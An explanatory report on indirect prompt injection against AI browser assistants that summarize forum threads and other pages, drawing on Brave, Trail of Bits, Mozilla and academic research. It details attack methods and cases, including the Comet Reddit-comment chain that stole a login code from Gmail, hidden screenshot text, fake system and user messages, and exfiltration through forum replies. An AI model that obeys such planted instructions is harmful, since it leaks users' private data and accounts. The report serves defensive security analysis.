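# Risks of Summarizing User-Generated Pages with AI Browser Features

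## How a browser assistant summarizes a page that strangers have written

A browser assistant is an AI model that can read the open page and answer questions about it. It is either built into the browser or added as an extension. Apple, Google and Mozilla offer assistants in their browsers, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish extensions for Chrome. Summarizing is a standard use. Google's product page *Meet Gemini in Chrome* advertises summaries of "articles, pages, or threads".

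Unlike an article, a thread is a user-generated page, meaning a page on which people other than the site's operator can publish text. So are product reviews, blog comments and the README files that introduce public code projects. Anyone who can post on such a page can write a sentence meant for the assistant rather than human readers. A planted instruction is text that someone puts in a page so that an AI model reading the page will follow it. Security researchers call this act indirect prompt injection.

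*Fooling AI Agents* (2026), from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, distinguishes between direct and indirect prompt injection. In a direct injection, the attacker submits malicious text to the model, while in an indirect one, the attacker leaves the text on a web page, where someone else's assistant reads it during a routine task such as summarizing or translating. Planted instructions can also be benign. Unit 42 opens its article with a notice asking AI agents to treat the attack examples as educational and not to follow them.

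Suppose a home-repair forum has a 40-comment thread about a leaking dishwasher. Thirty-nine of the comments discuss hoses, door seals and whether to call a plumber. Comment 27, from a day-old account, starts with a remark about seals, followed by instructions for any AI assistant processing the page to present a certain brand of sealant as the thread's consensus, and to find the reader's latest order confirmation in their email and post it as a reply. A reader, Nora, opens the thread, sees how long it is and clicks "summarize this page".

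### From the click to the summary

The browser first collects the page. According to Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome*, opening the assistant in Chrome shares the current tab by default, and the user can add up to ten more. The browser then converts the page into a form the model can process.

Next it combines the page with a request, which is usually longer than the label on the button. Mozilla's *Access AI chatbots in Firefox* includes some of Firefox's wording. When a user selects text and picks "Summarize", Firefox writes a message with the page's name, the selected text, and a request for a precise and concise summary with headers and bulleted lists. To summarize a whole page, Firefox sends the page's content and title, along with the prompt, to the chatbot company the user has chosen.

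The combined message goes to a language model, a program that generates a continuation of the text it receives. The model may run on a company's servers or on the user's own device. Firefox for the iPhone does both, depending on the device. Mozilla's *On Firefox for iOS, summarize a page with a shake* explains that an iPhone 15 Pro or later with iOS 26 produces the summary on the phone, using Apple's model, while for other devices the browser sends the page text to Mozilla's cloud service. Summarizing on the phone protects the user's privacy from the server, but the phone's model still receives comment 27 with the rest of the thread.

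Finally, the browser shows Nora a few lines about hoses and seals. If the model has followed comment 27, one of those lines recommends the sealant in the same typeface and tone as the others. Unless the assistant cites its passages, she can't tell that the "consensus" is one stranger's post. Mozilla's *Use Firefox to summarize webpages* warns of an accidental version of this problem, in which the summary repeats a mistake from the page.

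### One stream of text

What Nora sees is a web page with a panel beside it. What the model receives is closer to a single long document, made up roughly of these parts:

1. standing instructions from the company that built the assistant
2. Nora's request, or the longer prompt behind the button
3. the title of the page, and often its address
4. the thread itself, with comment 27 somewhere past the middle

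The model receives text from several writers as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), although a person would recognize that those writers have very different rights to give orders. According to *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya et al., 2026), the vulnerability arises because many applications put developer instructions and third-party data into one natural-language context, with no reliable way to keep them distinct.

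Older software, such as a well-built database application, can avoid this kind of problem by sending a command separately from its data. If a customer types a command into the "name" field, the database stores it as a name and doesn't run it. An ordinary language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. It can't separate them by grammar either, because the honest comments in Nora's thread also contain commands, such as "turn off the water," "don't buy the cheap hose," and "check the filter first." The model has to report those commands and obey only Nora's, and it has to tell them apart by their meaning.

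Developers label the text that comes from the page. DEJAN's *Google Uses Chrome to Supply Context to Gemini Chat*, a set of tests by a search-marketing agency, reports that Gemini receives page text inside a structure whose name marks it as outside material. (DEJAN got this by asking Gemini what it had received, so the details may be inaccurate.) Companies also train their models to distrust orders that come from web content. These measures help, but the label is only more text in the same input, and training makes the model likely, but not certain, to respond correctly. OpenAI calls resistance to such attacks a "hard, open problem". In October 2025 the developer Simon Willison quoted OpenAI's security chief calling prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem".

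### What the page turns into

A page representation is the form in which a page reaches the model. The four in common use differ in how they treat text that a person cannot see. Khodayari and colleagues catalogued the usual ways to hide such text. Some of it sits in parts of the page's code that browsers never display, such as code comments and metadata. Other text is on the page, but its author has matched its color to the background, covered it with another element, pushed it outside the visible area or shrunk it to almost nothing.

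The last column of the table covers the case where the forum lets users color their text and whoever posted comment 27 wrote the demands in white on a white background.

| Page representation | What it keeps | What it loses | The white-on-white demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The words | Layout, color, size, the boxes that separate one comment from the next | Arrive looking like any other sentence |
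| HTML | Tags, link addresses, scripts, code comments | The finished look of the page | Arrive along with any styling code in the page that hides them |
| Structured snapshot | Text in visual order, headings, links, buttons, form fields | Scripts, code comments, most content that the browser has not drawn | Arrive as text, perhaps without their color |
| Screenshot | What is on the screen at that moment | Everything further down the page, and where links lead | Do not show |

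Converting a page to plain text removes the clues along with the clutter, and in tests by Khodayari and colleagues, models obeyed planted instructions most often when given plain text. HTML keeps the clues but is bulky, and a long page can exceed the amount of text a model can accept at once. The researchers also tested the raw response, which is the HTML plus the headers that a web server sends before the page and that readers don't see.

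Gemini in Chrome uses the structured snapshot. *Annotated Page Content (APC)*, a technical note from Chromium, the open-source project Chrome is built on, describes how it works. The browser goes through its layout tree, the internal record of what it has drawn, and notes each piece of text with its size, emphasis, color and position, as well as every link and control. It leaves out scripts and any passwords the user hasn't made visible. It can then convert the result into Markdown, a lightweight text format, with numbered elements so that an assistant can specify which one to click. On one homepage, DEJAN counted 471 elements in the browser's record and 198 in what reached Gemini. DEJAN's published Markdown samples show headings and emphasis but no colors.

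Working from the layout tree removes much hidden material, such as code comments, because the browser never draws it. But white text on a white background remains, because the browser draws it even though users can't see it. A change to Chromium's *blink*, the engine that lays out pages, also adds content that is not laid out but that a user could reach with the browser's "find" function. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its accompanying answers tell users that some of the page content Gemini uses "might not be visible to you".

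The snapshot also tags content with its origin, which is roughly the website it came from. This helps when a page embeds an advertisement or a video from another site. It doesn't help with Nora's thread, where she would need to tell authors apart, because the question and all 40 comments come from the forum and carry the same tag.

A screenshot comes closest to what the user sees, but assistants combine it with other forms of the page, so hidden text can still reach the model. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says that its model, Claude, takes screenshots of the tabs it works in. The extension also asks for permission to read page text, and the same help page warns that a harmless-looking email could contain invisible text that Claude mistakes for a request from the user. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* documentation also lists both page text and screenshots among the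 things that enter the model's context.

The demand in comment 27 may go unnoticed without any of these tricks. Many forums give commenters little control over styling, so a site's owner can hide text more easily than a guest can. But someone who asks for a summary of 40 comments probably won't read them all, and may never see a demand written in plain black text two-thirds of the way down.

### Three kinds of assistant

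So far, comment 27 is only text in the model's input. Its possible effects depend on what the model is connected to.

A read-only summarizer can produce text about a page but cannot open other pages, use accounts or store memories. Firefox for the iPhone has one that works on pages of fewer than 5,000 words and, according to Mozilla, draws on no source beyond the page. Safari also has one. In Apple's guide for macOS Sequoia, the user opens the Reader view of a page and clicks "Summarize". The sealant from comment 27 might still appear in a summary by such an assistant, but the assistant could not meet the demand for the order confirmation because it has no access to a mailbox.

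A chat sidebar with memory and connected accounts can bring material from outside the page into a conversation beside it. Gemini's side panel in Chrome is the clearest example. Google's *Get started with Gemini in Chrome* says that it connects to Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and Google's privacy pages describe settings that let Gemini draw on memory and past chats. Similarly, the Chat mode in OpenAI's Chrome extension can gather information from the user's open tabs and use their whole ChatGPT history. Firefox's desktop sidebar opens a chatbot of the user's choice (Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Le Chat or Copilot), so what it can access presumably depends on what the user has connected to that company's account. If Nora's sidebar can search her mail, the model can access the order confirmation, though conversation alone does not let it post the confirmation to the forum. A sidebar that stores memories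 could also carry something from comment 27 into conversations Nora has after closing the tab.

An acting assistant, often called a browser agent, can also open pages, click, type or send data for the user. Three such products were current in late 2026:

- **Claude in Chrome.** Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists reading, clicking, typing, navigating and filling in forms. The side panel starts in a mode called "Automatically approve", in which Claude checks its own actions and pauses only when one needs the user's approval.
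- **Gemini's auto browse.** Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* gives shopping comparisons, ticket searches and fetching receipts as examples. The user can take over at any point, and can permit Gemini to sign in to sites with help from Google's password manager.
- **ChatGPT's Work mode.** Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*, reported that OpenAI added tab control to its Chrome extension on October 15. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT can now do more in Google Chrome*, noted that it can fill in forms with details from the user's ChatGPT history and connected plugins.

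OpenAI's browser, Atlas, still appears in many older lists of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, the company scheduled Atlas to stop working on August 9, 2026, and moved its functions into the ChatGPT desktop app and the Chrome extension.

A single product can belong to more than one of these kinds. Rijo points out that ChatGPT's extension only reads tabs in Chat but operates them in Work. In Chrome, a setting named "Let Gemini browse for you" controls whether Gemini may act. Anthropic gives summarizing the user's open tabs as a typical job for the Claude side panel, which can also click and type. A person who wants only a summary may therefore be asking a system that can do much more.

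Assistants that can act matter so much here because they can work in a signed-in session, where the browser is already logged in to the user's accounts and whoever controls it can use them. OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT can work in the user's regular Chrome, "including sites where you're already signed in". It also offers a browser inside its desktop app, which it describes as having its own separate state and recommends for public pages. Even an assistant that only reads pages can see whatever the session displays. When DEJAN opened an online banking page and asked Gemini for the account balance, Gemini gave the correct figure.

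Browsers have long used the same-origin policy to stop one website from reading another's data. Code on the forum's page cannot read Nora's webmail, even when both are open in neighboring tabs. The policy applies to code in web pages, but an assistant is not part of any page, and the user has given it access to several sites at once. Cohen (2025), in *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing*, observes that the policy therefore does not stop an assistant from obeying malicious instructions, and cites a demonstration in which a Reddit comment made Perplexity's Comet browser act against its user.

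If the assistant can act in the browser and Nora is signed in to her mail and the forum, it could carry out the second demand in comment 27. It could open her mail, copy the order confirmation, which contains her name and home address, and post it on the forum under her account for the stranger to read. Security researchers call this exfiltration, the sending of a user's private data to an attacker. Neither the forum nor the mail service would detect a break-in, because every request would come from Nora's own browser, where she is logged in.

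## The case for treating user-written pages as the riskiest to summarize

The stranger in Nora's thread needed only a forum account, and the case for treating user-written pages as the riskiest to summarize starts from that fact. Its best-known evidence is in *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, two security specialists at the browser company Brave. In their demonstration, which Cohen cites, one Reddit comment made Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, act against its user. They blamed Comet's design rather than Reddit, and they did not rank types of page by risk. Still, most of the argument against user-written pages comes from their work and that of other security researchers who share their worry about comments.

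### What an open page offers an attacker

An attacker who posts on a forum doesn't have to set up a website and bring people to it, because someone else has already done that. Chaikin and Sahib stress that the attacker can plant instructions on a site they don't control. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits extends the point to any website that displays other users' content, including Slack, LinkedIn, GitHub, Hacker News and Wikipedia. Parker (2025), writing for Google's Chrome security team in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, also lists user reviews among the places where planted instructions can appear.

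Trail of Bits compares the attack to persistent cross-site scripting, an older technique in which someone posts program code on a website and every later visitor's browser runs it. One post can reach many victims without the attacker contacting any of them. Websites can block cross-site scripting by converting the characters that mark code into ordinary text, but this doesn't stop a planted instruction, which is already ordinary text.

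Readers also trust a post because they trust the site it appears on. Someone who would never open a link from a stranger will open a popular Reddit thread without hesitation. Companies trust sites in the same way when they restrict their AI agents to a list of approved websites. *IPI-proxy* (2026), a paper on a tool for testing such agents, observes that these lists block crude lures but still let attackers in through any comment field or wiki page they can write to on an approved site.

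User-written pages are also risky because they can have many authors. A reader can judge a news article by its publisher, but a thread may have 40 authors, and the model receives all of their comments under one site's name. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the problem as a mismatch of authority, in which a page's author may decide what the page contains but has no right to redefine the user's task. A commenter has even less authority, since they control only one comment. A reader might discount advice from a day-old account, but the model can do so only if the converted page still includes the account's age and the model takes it into account. The model also has to judge whether each comment contains instructions meant for it.

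Forum features can also hide text from people while leaving it available to the model. Reddit lets anyone put text, such as a discussion of a film's ending, behind a spoiler tag, which covers it until the reader clicks on it. The covered text is still part of the page, and an assistant that works from the page's text can receive it uncovered.

Finally, a forum's reply box gives an attacker a way to get stolen data out. A browser may block an assistant from contacting an unfamiliar server, but a reply on the forum looks like normal use, and the attacker can read it by returning to the thread. Trail of Bits found that Instagram direct messages could serve the same purpose. Its testers sent a user a message with planted instructions, and when the user asked for a summary of the page or the latest message, the assistant collected contact names or snippets of other messages. It could then send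 them out through the Instagram chat. The planted text, the private data and the means of sending it out were all on one website, so confining the assistant to that site would not have prevented the leak.

### One click on a Reddit thread

Brave was developing Leo, an assistant that could act for users, and examined other companies' products for comparison. Chaikin and Sahib found that when a user asked Comet to summarize a page, it passed part of the page to its model without distinguishing the page's text from the user's request. They demonstrated this with a Reddit post that had one malicious comment, whose instructions were hidden behind a spoiler tag.

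The user in the demonstration opens the post, clicks "Summarize the current webpage" and does nothing more. Comet's assistant then takes these steps:

1. It opens the user's account page at Perplexity and copies the email address.
2. It goes to a slightly altered form of Perplexity's web address and asks to log in with that email address. Perplexity responds by emailing a one-time code.
3. It opens Gmail, where the user is already logged in, and reads the code.
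4. It replies to the Reddit comment with both the email address and the code.

The attacker reads the reply and can take over the victim's Perplexity account.

The second step relied on an altered address because the user was already logged in to Perplexity, so the usual address would not have offered a login form. The altered address led to the same service, but the browser treated it as a different site, where the existing login did not apply. The strict separation between sites, which normally protects users, helped the attacker here. The one-time code also failed to protect the user. It is supposed to prove that the person logging in controls the mailbox, but in a signed-in session the assistant could read the mailbox.

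The same-origin policy did not prevent the leak in the Comet demonstration, because it checks only requests made by scripts. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a script on one page requests data from another, the browser compares the two pages' scheme (such as https), host name and port number, and refuses the request unless all three match. In the demonstration, no script on Reddit requested anything from Gmail. The assistant opened Gmail as a separate page, kept what it read in its working history, and typed it into Reddit.

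The same-origin policy has never applied to a person who copies text from one tab and pastes it into another, because the browser assumes the person means to do it. Comet's assistant moved the data in much the same way, with the user's full privileges but without the user's knowledge. According to Chaikin and Sahib, cross-origin resource sharing, which lets a website grant other sites access to its data, was just as useless.

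The demonstration is a proof of concept in which the researchers wrote the comment themselves and aimed it at one product. It shows that a single click on a summary button can set off the whole chain. It does not give a success rate or show that criminals were doing the same.

### The fixes and what followed

Chaikin and Sahib give this timeline for 2025:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 25 | Brave discovers the flaw and reports it to Perplexity |
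| July 27 | Perplexity acknowledges it and makes a first fix |
| July 28 | Brave retests, finds the fix incomplete and sends more details |
| August 11 | Brave gives one week's notice that it will publish |
| August 13 | Brave's final test suggests that the fix now works |
| August 20 | Brave publishes the details |

Brave kept testing after publication and found that Perplexity still had not fully dealt with "the kind of attack described here". Brave reported the problem again and added a note to its post. PPC Land's *comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying, "This vulnerability is fixed." Perplexity said it had worked directly with Brave on the repair. Both companies could be right if Perplexity meant the exact sequence in the demonstration and Brave meant the wider class of attacks.

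Perplexity already knew about the wider class of prompt injection attacks. Before Comet's launch, it had hired outside auditors, who extracted private Gmail data with four techniques, according to Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026). On October 22, 2025, Perplexity's own security team wrote that malicious prompt injection "remains an unsolved problem across the industry", a statement PPC Land also reports.

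Since then Perplexity has closed at least one other route. Zenity Labs, a security research group, reported in October 2025 that a calendar invitation could make Comet leak files from the user's computer. Perplexity rated the flaw critical and changed the browser's code to block the assistant's access to local files. Zenity confirmed in February 2026 that the fix worked. This kind of block works even when the model follows the planted text, but this one covers only local files and would not have protected Gmail.

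The most recent direct evidence on comments is a June 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, who built imitations of Reddit, GitHub and other sites so that no real data could escape. In each run, the assistant first handled private information on one page, such as a mailbox or a pharmacy account, then did an ordinary task on a second page containing planted instructions. On the imitation Reddit pages, Comet wrote the private data into the page in 18 of 30 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its model, 20 of 30 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and about half with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's Atlas, since discontinued, did so in 20 of 30.

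These figures come from an easier attack than the one in 2025. The assistant already had the private data in its history, so it did not have to fetch it from another account. The tasks also included posting comments, so it was going to write on the page anyway. The study shows that text in a Reddit-style thread could still make Comet act against its user in mid-2026. It is less clear whether a request for a summary alone could still set off the full sequence. Brave's post still carries the note about incomplete mitigation and records no later fix.

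Brave is a competitor that profits when Comet looks unsafe, which should affect how much weight its account gets. Its own product faces the same difficulty, as Willison (2025) pointed out within days in *Agentic Browser Security*, a commentary on Brave's post. Brave had suggested that browsers should clearly separate the user's instructions from the page's contents, and Willison replied that nobody had yet shown a convincing way to do it. Brave has since released its own "AI browsing" for testing, available in all versions of the browser since May 2026. Users have to switch it on, and it runs in a separate profile without their usual logins. Brave still tells testers that these safeguards do not eliminate prompt injection.

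The finding doesn't depend on Brave's good faith, because Perplexity acknowledged and patched the flaw, and its own auditors had already got into Gmail by similar means. Sahib also says in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's security recommendations in Atlas, but that is one side's account of the work's influence.

### Instructions inside a picture

In Brave's next disclosure, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib found that hidden text can also reach an assistant through a screenshot. White text on a white background does not show in a screenshot, but text that differs only slightly in color from its background can get through. Comet lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. The researchers put faint light blue text on a yellow background, which a person would be very unlikely to notice. Comet extracted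 the words, perhaps with text-recognition software, and passed them to the model along with the user's question.

Willison's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* describes an example in which the picture shows a yellow wall with wooden shutters and the user asks only who the author is. Hidden writing in the picture sends the assistant to the user's Perplexity account page to get their email address, then to an outside URL that contains that email address. Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on October 1, 2025 and published it on October 21. Willison noted that Brave's post did not make clear whether Perplexity had fixed it.

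This matters for user-generated pages because many of them accept pictures. A forum can stop guests from choosing the color of their text, but a guest who uploads a photograph controls every pixel in it. If Nora's stranger had attached a picture of a worn door seal, the demands could have been hidden in the picture. The attack is narrower than the Reddit one because the user has to take a screenshot, at least in the form Brave tested, but a moderator who reads every comment would probably still miss it.

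### Site owners can plant text too

The main objection to this whole line of argument is that a site's owner can plant instructions as easily as a commenter can, and often more easily. Brave's own later findings support the objection. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*, put fully transparent text on a web page under the attacker's control. When the user asked Opera's AI browser about the page, its assistant went to the user's Opera account, copied the email address and sent it to the attacker. The authors themselves compare this with the Reddit case. (Opera had a fix in place a week after the report, and Brave's test found that it worked.)

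Chaikin and Sahib found that visible text on a page could take control of Fellou, another AI browser, when a user asked it just to visit the page, without requesting a summary. In their demonstration, as Willison recounts it, the assistant opened Gmail and leaked the title of a recent email.

Measurements also suggest that site owners pose a greater risk than users who post on their pages. Khodayari and colleagues attributed 80.6% of the planted instructions in their web crawl to site operators and 1.8% to comments and similar user posts. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Comet and Atlas leaked data most often on imitation Google Forms, where the attacker acts as the owner. They did so in at least 28 of 30 runs with every model, compared with 20 or fewer on the Reddit pages. This comparison is somewhat unfair to owners, because forms exist to collect information and it normally makes sense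 for an assistant to type personal details into one.

Defenders of the argument can accept all of this and reply that readers choose which sites to trust but not who comments there. Most people are somewhat cautious about unfamiliar websites, which gives them some protection against a malicious owner. That caution gives Nora almost no protection against comment 27, because she has used the forum for years and has every reason to trust the people who run it. Checking a thread once isn't enough either, because someone can add a harmful comment an hour later. Commenters also have less to lose if someone discovers planted instructions, since they would lose only a free account, whereas the owner of an established site could lose a business.

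The strength of this reply depends on how people browse. Someone who summarizes whatever a search engine returns isn't choosing sites by trust, so a stranger's website is no safer for them than a stranger's comment. Forums also have moderators and downvotes, which remove a lot of junk, while nobody moderates what a malicious site owner publishes. An attacker who breaks into a respected site also gains the owner's control over its pages and benefits from its reputation.

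The argument from open authorship works best as a claim about misplaced trust. On a site the reader already relies on, the parts that strangers can write deserve less trust than the rest. The Comet demonstration alone can't establish the larger claim that user-generated pages are the riskiest of all, because the theft also depended on what Comet's assistant could do.

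## The case that the assistant's permissions matter more than the page

The rival view is that the harm from summarizing a page depends mainly on what the assistant can reach, because any page can carry planted text. The theft that Brave demonstrated would have failed at its third step if Comet's assistant had been unable to open Gmail, whatever the Reddit comment contained. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, an April 2026 report for the security company Forcepoint, Sewani writes, "A browser AI that can only summarize is low-risk." Sewani considers an agent that can send emails, run commands on a computer or make payments a high-impact target.

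An attacker can use a page that contains no planted text. In November 2025 the security company Cato Networks published HashJack, a technique that hides instructions in a link. Everything after the "#" in a web address stays in the browser, which normally uses it to jump to a spot on the page. Some assistants passed the whole address to their model, including any instructions an attacker had put after the "#". The link could lead to the real website of a bank or newspaper, and the site's owner would find nothing on the page to remove.

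The damage varied by product. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Comet acted on the hidden instructions automatically and sent details such as email addresses to the attacker's server. Microsoft's Copilot in the Edge browser and Gemini in Chrome were also exploitable, but restrictions on their actions and links reduced the risk. These results fit the argument that permissions matter more than the page, although the products also differ in their models and safeguards, which could explain some of the variation.

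The expected harm from a summary is roughly the chance that the model receives a planted instruction, times the chance that it obeys, times the damage that obeying can do. Filters and training lower the chance that it obeys, but *Building Browser Agents* (2025) observes that such defenses do not eliminate any class of attack, and that even a minimal failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email, banking or company software. If an assistant obeys one planted instruction in a hundred and meets fifty of them over several years, the chance that it obeys at least one is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%, assuming the encounters are independent. If the assistant can only summarize, the user gets a misleading paragraph, but if it can also read mail, the user could lose an account.

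### How permissions combine

Trail of Bits worked out how each added permission makes an attack worse. An attacker who can only get text into the conversation can plant false information there. If the assistant can also send requests to the internet, the attacker can steal whatever the user has told it. If it can read the user's accounts as well, the attacker can steal their contents the same way.

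An assistant that can change the browser's state creates a different danger. Trail of Bits put a login link and planted instructions on a malicious page. When the user asked for a summary, the assistant opened the link and silently logged the user in to the attacker's account. A user who didn't notice might then enter private information there.

It is difficult to stop an assistant from sending out stolen data. The testers got around lists of approved websites by having the assistant request made-up addresses that contained the data and were under an approved domain. An attacker who can watch the unencrypted lookup traffic can read the data there. The testers also hid data in Google searches, next to rare search terms whose use a website owner can monitor. For the short term, Trail of Bits recommends keeping private data away from the assistant by running its tools in a separate browser instance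 that doesn't share the user's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in. The drawback is that the assistant can't use the accounts that make it convenient.

### Five routes into Gmail

The audit that Perplexity commissioned before launching Comet shows what an assistant with broad permissions can do on an ordinary website. Trail of Bits carried it out in April 2025 and published it in February 2026. The testers first mapped how Comet's tools, which could fetch pages, control the browser and search the browsing history, moved data between the user's computer and Perplexity's servers. They then built five attacks from four techniques:

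1. **Summarization instructions.** The page includes directions for how to summarize it, which the assistant often followed because the user had asked for a summary.
2. **Fake security mechanisms.** The page presents its demands as a CAPTCHA (a test for telling people from programs) or some other safety check.
3. **Fake system instructions.** The text imitates the format of messages from the company that runs the assistant.
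4. **Fake user requests.** The text imitates a message from the user.

In all five attacks, the user asked for a summary of an attacker's page, and the user's Gmail data ended up on the attacker's server. Several attacks used a redirect, an address that forwards the browser to another one. In one attack, the attacker wrote on the page that its content was split into three fragments, which the assistant had to fetch and combine. The first fragment's address redirected to Gmail. Because the user was logged in, the assistant received the contents of the mailbox, treated them as part of the page and sent them off with the rest.

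In another attack, a fake validation service took the Gmail data and reported that the content was safe. In a two-stage version, a forged user message granted permission to share personal information, and a second page then exploited that permission.

One result suggests that the model's resistance is hard to predict. A fake system warning worked when it contained spelling mistakes that the testers had made by accident. After they corrected the mistakes, the assistant identified the warning as fraudulent and ignored it.

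All of these attacks required access to the mailbox, even though none required a forum or comment section. Trail of Bits therefore advises companies to give an assistant only the permissions its core function requires. The audit tested a pre-launch version and reports no success rates. Perplexity's security lead said the work had helped the company close the gaps by launch. However, Brave's researchers reached Gmail through the released product three months after the audit.

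*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of AI agents' safety features, gave Comet its highest autonomy rating. It noted that ChatGPT's agent paused for approval before sensitive operations, while Comet continued on its own once started.

### What seven browsers let their assistants reach

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), two computer scientists at the University of Washington, tested permissions more systematically in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. In January and February 2026, they examined seven browsers using test pages about a fictional Alice and the animals she likes. Typically, the outer page contained a sentence about cats, and an embedded frame showing a page from another site contained one about horses. If an assistant mentioned horses when asked about Alice, it had read across the boundary between the two sites.

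| Assistant | Read frames from other sites | Typed into a page when the user asked | Used earlier chats about other pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Only after permission to switch to Agent Mode | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | Yes, with auto browse | Yes |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copilot in Edge | No | No | No |
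| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | Yes |

A "yes" means the assistant did something at least once, and a "no" means it failed in repeated attempts. The researchers often couldn't tell whether an assistant was unable to do something or had declined to. A browser can be strict in one respect and open in another. For example, Copilot ignored frames but read open tabs from different sites without asking for permission.

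Atlas in Agent Mode, Gemini, Claude and Comet could each read content from another site and type into a page. In these four, the separation between sites was only as strong as the model's resistance to planted instructions. The researchers built a working attack on Atlas. The outer page embedded a frame from another site and contained planted instructions on what a summary should include and where to enter it. When the user asked for a summary, Atlas included the frame's content and typed the summary into a form, which automatically sent it to the attacker.

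The attack also worked in reverse, with a malicious frame stealing from the page around it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider this direction more worrying, because sites with private data often block other sites from embedding them, while many pages embed advertisements from outside companies.

For Gemini, Claude and Comet, the researchers showed only that the conditions for such an attack existed. All three assistants refused to follow a simple instruction on a test page, even though the user had asked them to do what the page instructed. The researchers didn't try to develop sophisticated planted instructions, so these refusals don't show that the assistants would resist a skilled attacker. OpenAI declined their report, saying it did not contain a full end-to-end prompt injection attack.

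Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider Brave, Edge and Firefox safer and warn most strongly about Claude in Chrome, which can run its own code inside web pages. Microsoft, which makes Edge, partly funded the research through gifts, but the tests are simple enough for others to repeat.

Embedded frames can cause a leak without any attacker. Wang and colleagues tested BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an assistant that can take actions. They placed private pages, such as a mailbox, in frames on imitation public pages, then had the assistant summarize the whole page and enter the summary in a text box. The assistant copied private data into the public page in every combination they tried. They saw no leaks when it visited the two pages separately and neither contained planted text.

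### Changing the permissions and leaving the page alone

If permissions matter most, restricting them should prevent theft even when the page and the model stay the same. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a control called SOPGuard to BrowserOS. SOPGuard labels each piece of data with the site it came from and keeps the label when the model rewrites the data. When the assistant is about to write labeled data into a page from a different site, SOPGuard stops it and prompts the user for approval. On their benchmark, unauthorized transfers fell to zero and tasks took about 2% to 6% longer. This is the best experimental evidence that permissions matter more than the page, although the protection depends on users reading the warning before they approve a transfer.

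Trail of Bits proposes a stricter rule that would not depend on the user's answer. Once an assistant has read a page from one site, it could send requests only to that site, and once it has read pages from several sites, it could send none. Under this rule, Nora's assistant could not have opened her mail after reading the forum thread. The rule would not have stopped the Instagram leak, because the data never left the site.

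The assistant's permissions determine the worst possible outcome, but the page still affects how often it happens. Comet, Atlas, and BrowserOS without SOPGuard all leaked data more often on imitation Google Forms than on imitation Reddit pages.

### Firefox and the prank that could read mail

Firefox AI Mode had the fewest powers of the assistants in the Washington study, so it is a good test of whether read-only summaries are nearly harmless. In about September 2025, freddy opened bug 1987081, *are Firefox AI summaries vulnerable to prompt injection?*, in Mozilla's public tracker. A Mastodon user had complained that Firefox inserted page text into its summary request without neutralizing characters that could break out of the quotation. In freddy's tests, text could escape from the labels around the page's title and contents, but the chatbot still tried to summarize it. The early judgment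 in the discussion was that this would "mostly be a vandalization/pranking issue", in which a website could change what appeared in the summary window.

A later commenter disagreed after experimenting with the chatbots. Besides making them print jokes, the commenter got them to open outside websites and save data to their stored memory of the user. The commenter guessed that an attacker could use this memory to advertise a product or slant answers to political questions, and might also be able to read its contents and send them out.

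Another participant had already pointed out that cleaning the input doesn't solve prompt injection and suggested also running summaries outside the logged-in session. A hijacked chatbot would then have no user data to leak and no accounts to use. The developer working on the bug removed fake copies of Firefox's labels, cleaned the prompts and reported changing the patch so it no longer ran under a logged-in session. Mozilla closed the bug in about January 2026 and listed the fix for Firefox 148, though the title of the final code change mentions only the cleaning.

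CyberInsider's *Firefox AI chatbot feature exposed users to email theft risk* recounts how, during that discussion, Florian Port of the German security firm ERNW found a more serious version of the problem. Insinuator's *Vulnerability Disclosure*, which ERNW published in June 2026, describes the attack. Port hid instructions in a page title so long that the browser tab showed only its harmless first words. When the user asked for a summary, Firefox put the whole title into a message to Copilot. Copilot then searched the user's connected email for the latest login code from a travel site and sent it to the attacker's server. The free version of Copilot could see only the subject, sender and time of each email, but that was enough because some companies put login codes in the subject line.

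Insinuator attributes the flaw to the way Firefox wrote the message on the user's behalf. Chatbot companies check emails and web pages for planted instructions, but they trust the user's own message, and Firefox had put a stranger's text into it. Mozilla appears to have responded by limiting the length of the page title, which makes an attack unlikely to succeed but leaves outside text in the user's message. When ERNW published, a separate bug with Copilot kept it from reproducing the attack.

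The Firefox case suggests that a summary button can be unsafe even if the browser can't act. This is consistent with the argument from permissions, because Copilot had access to email and could contact outside servers. For a summarizer to be read-only, every system that receives the page's text must be read-only too.

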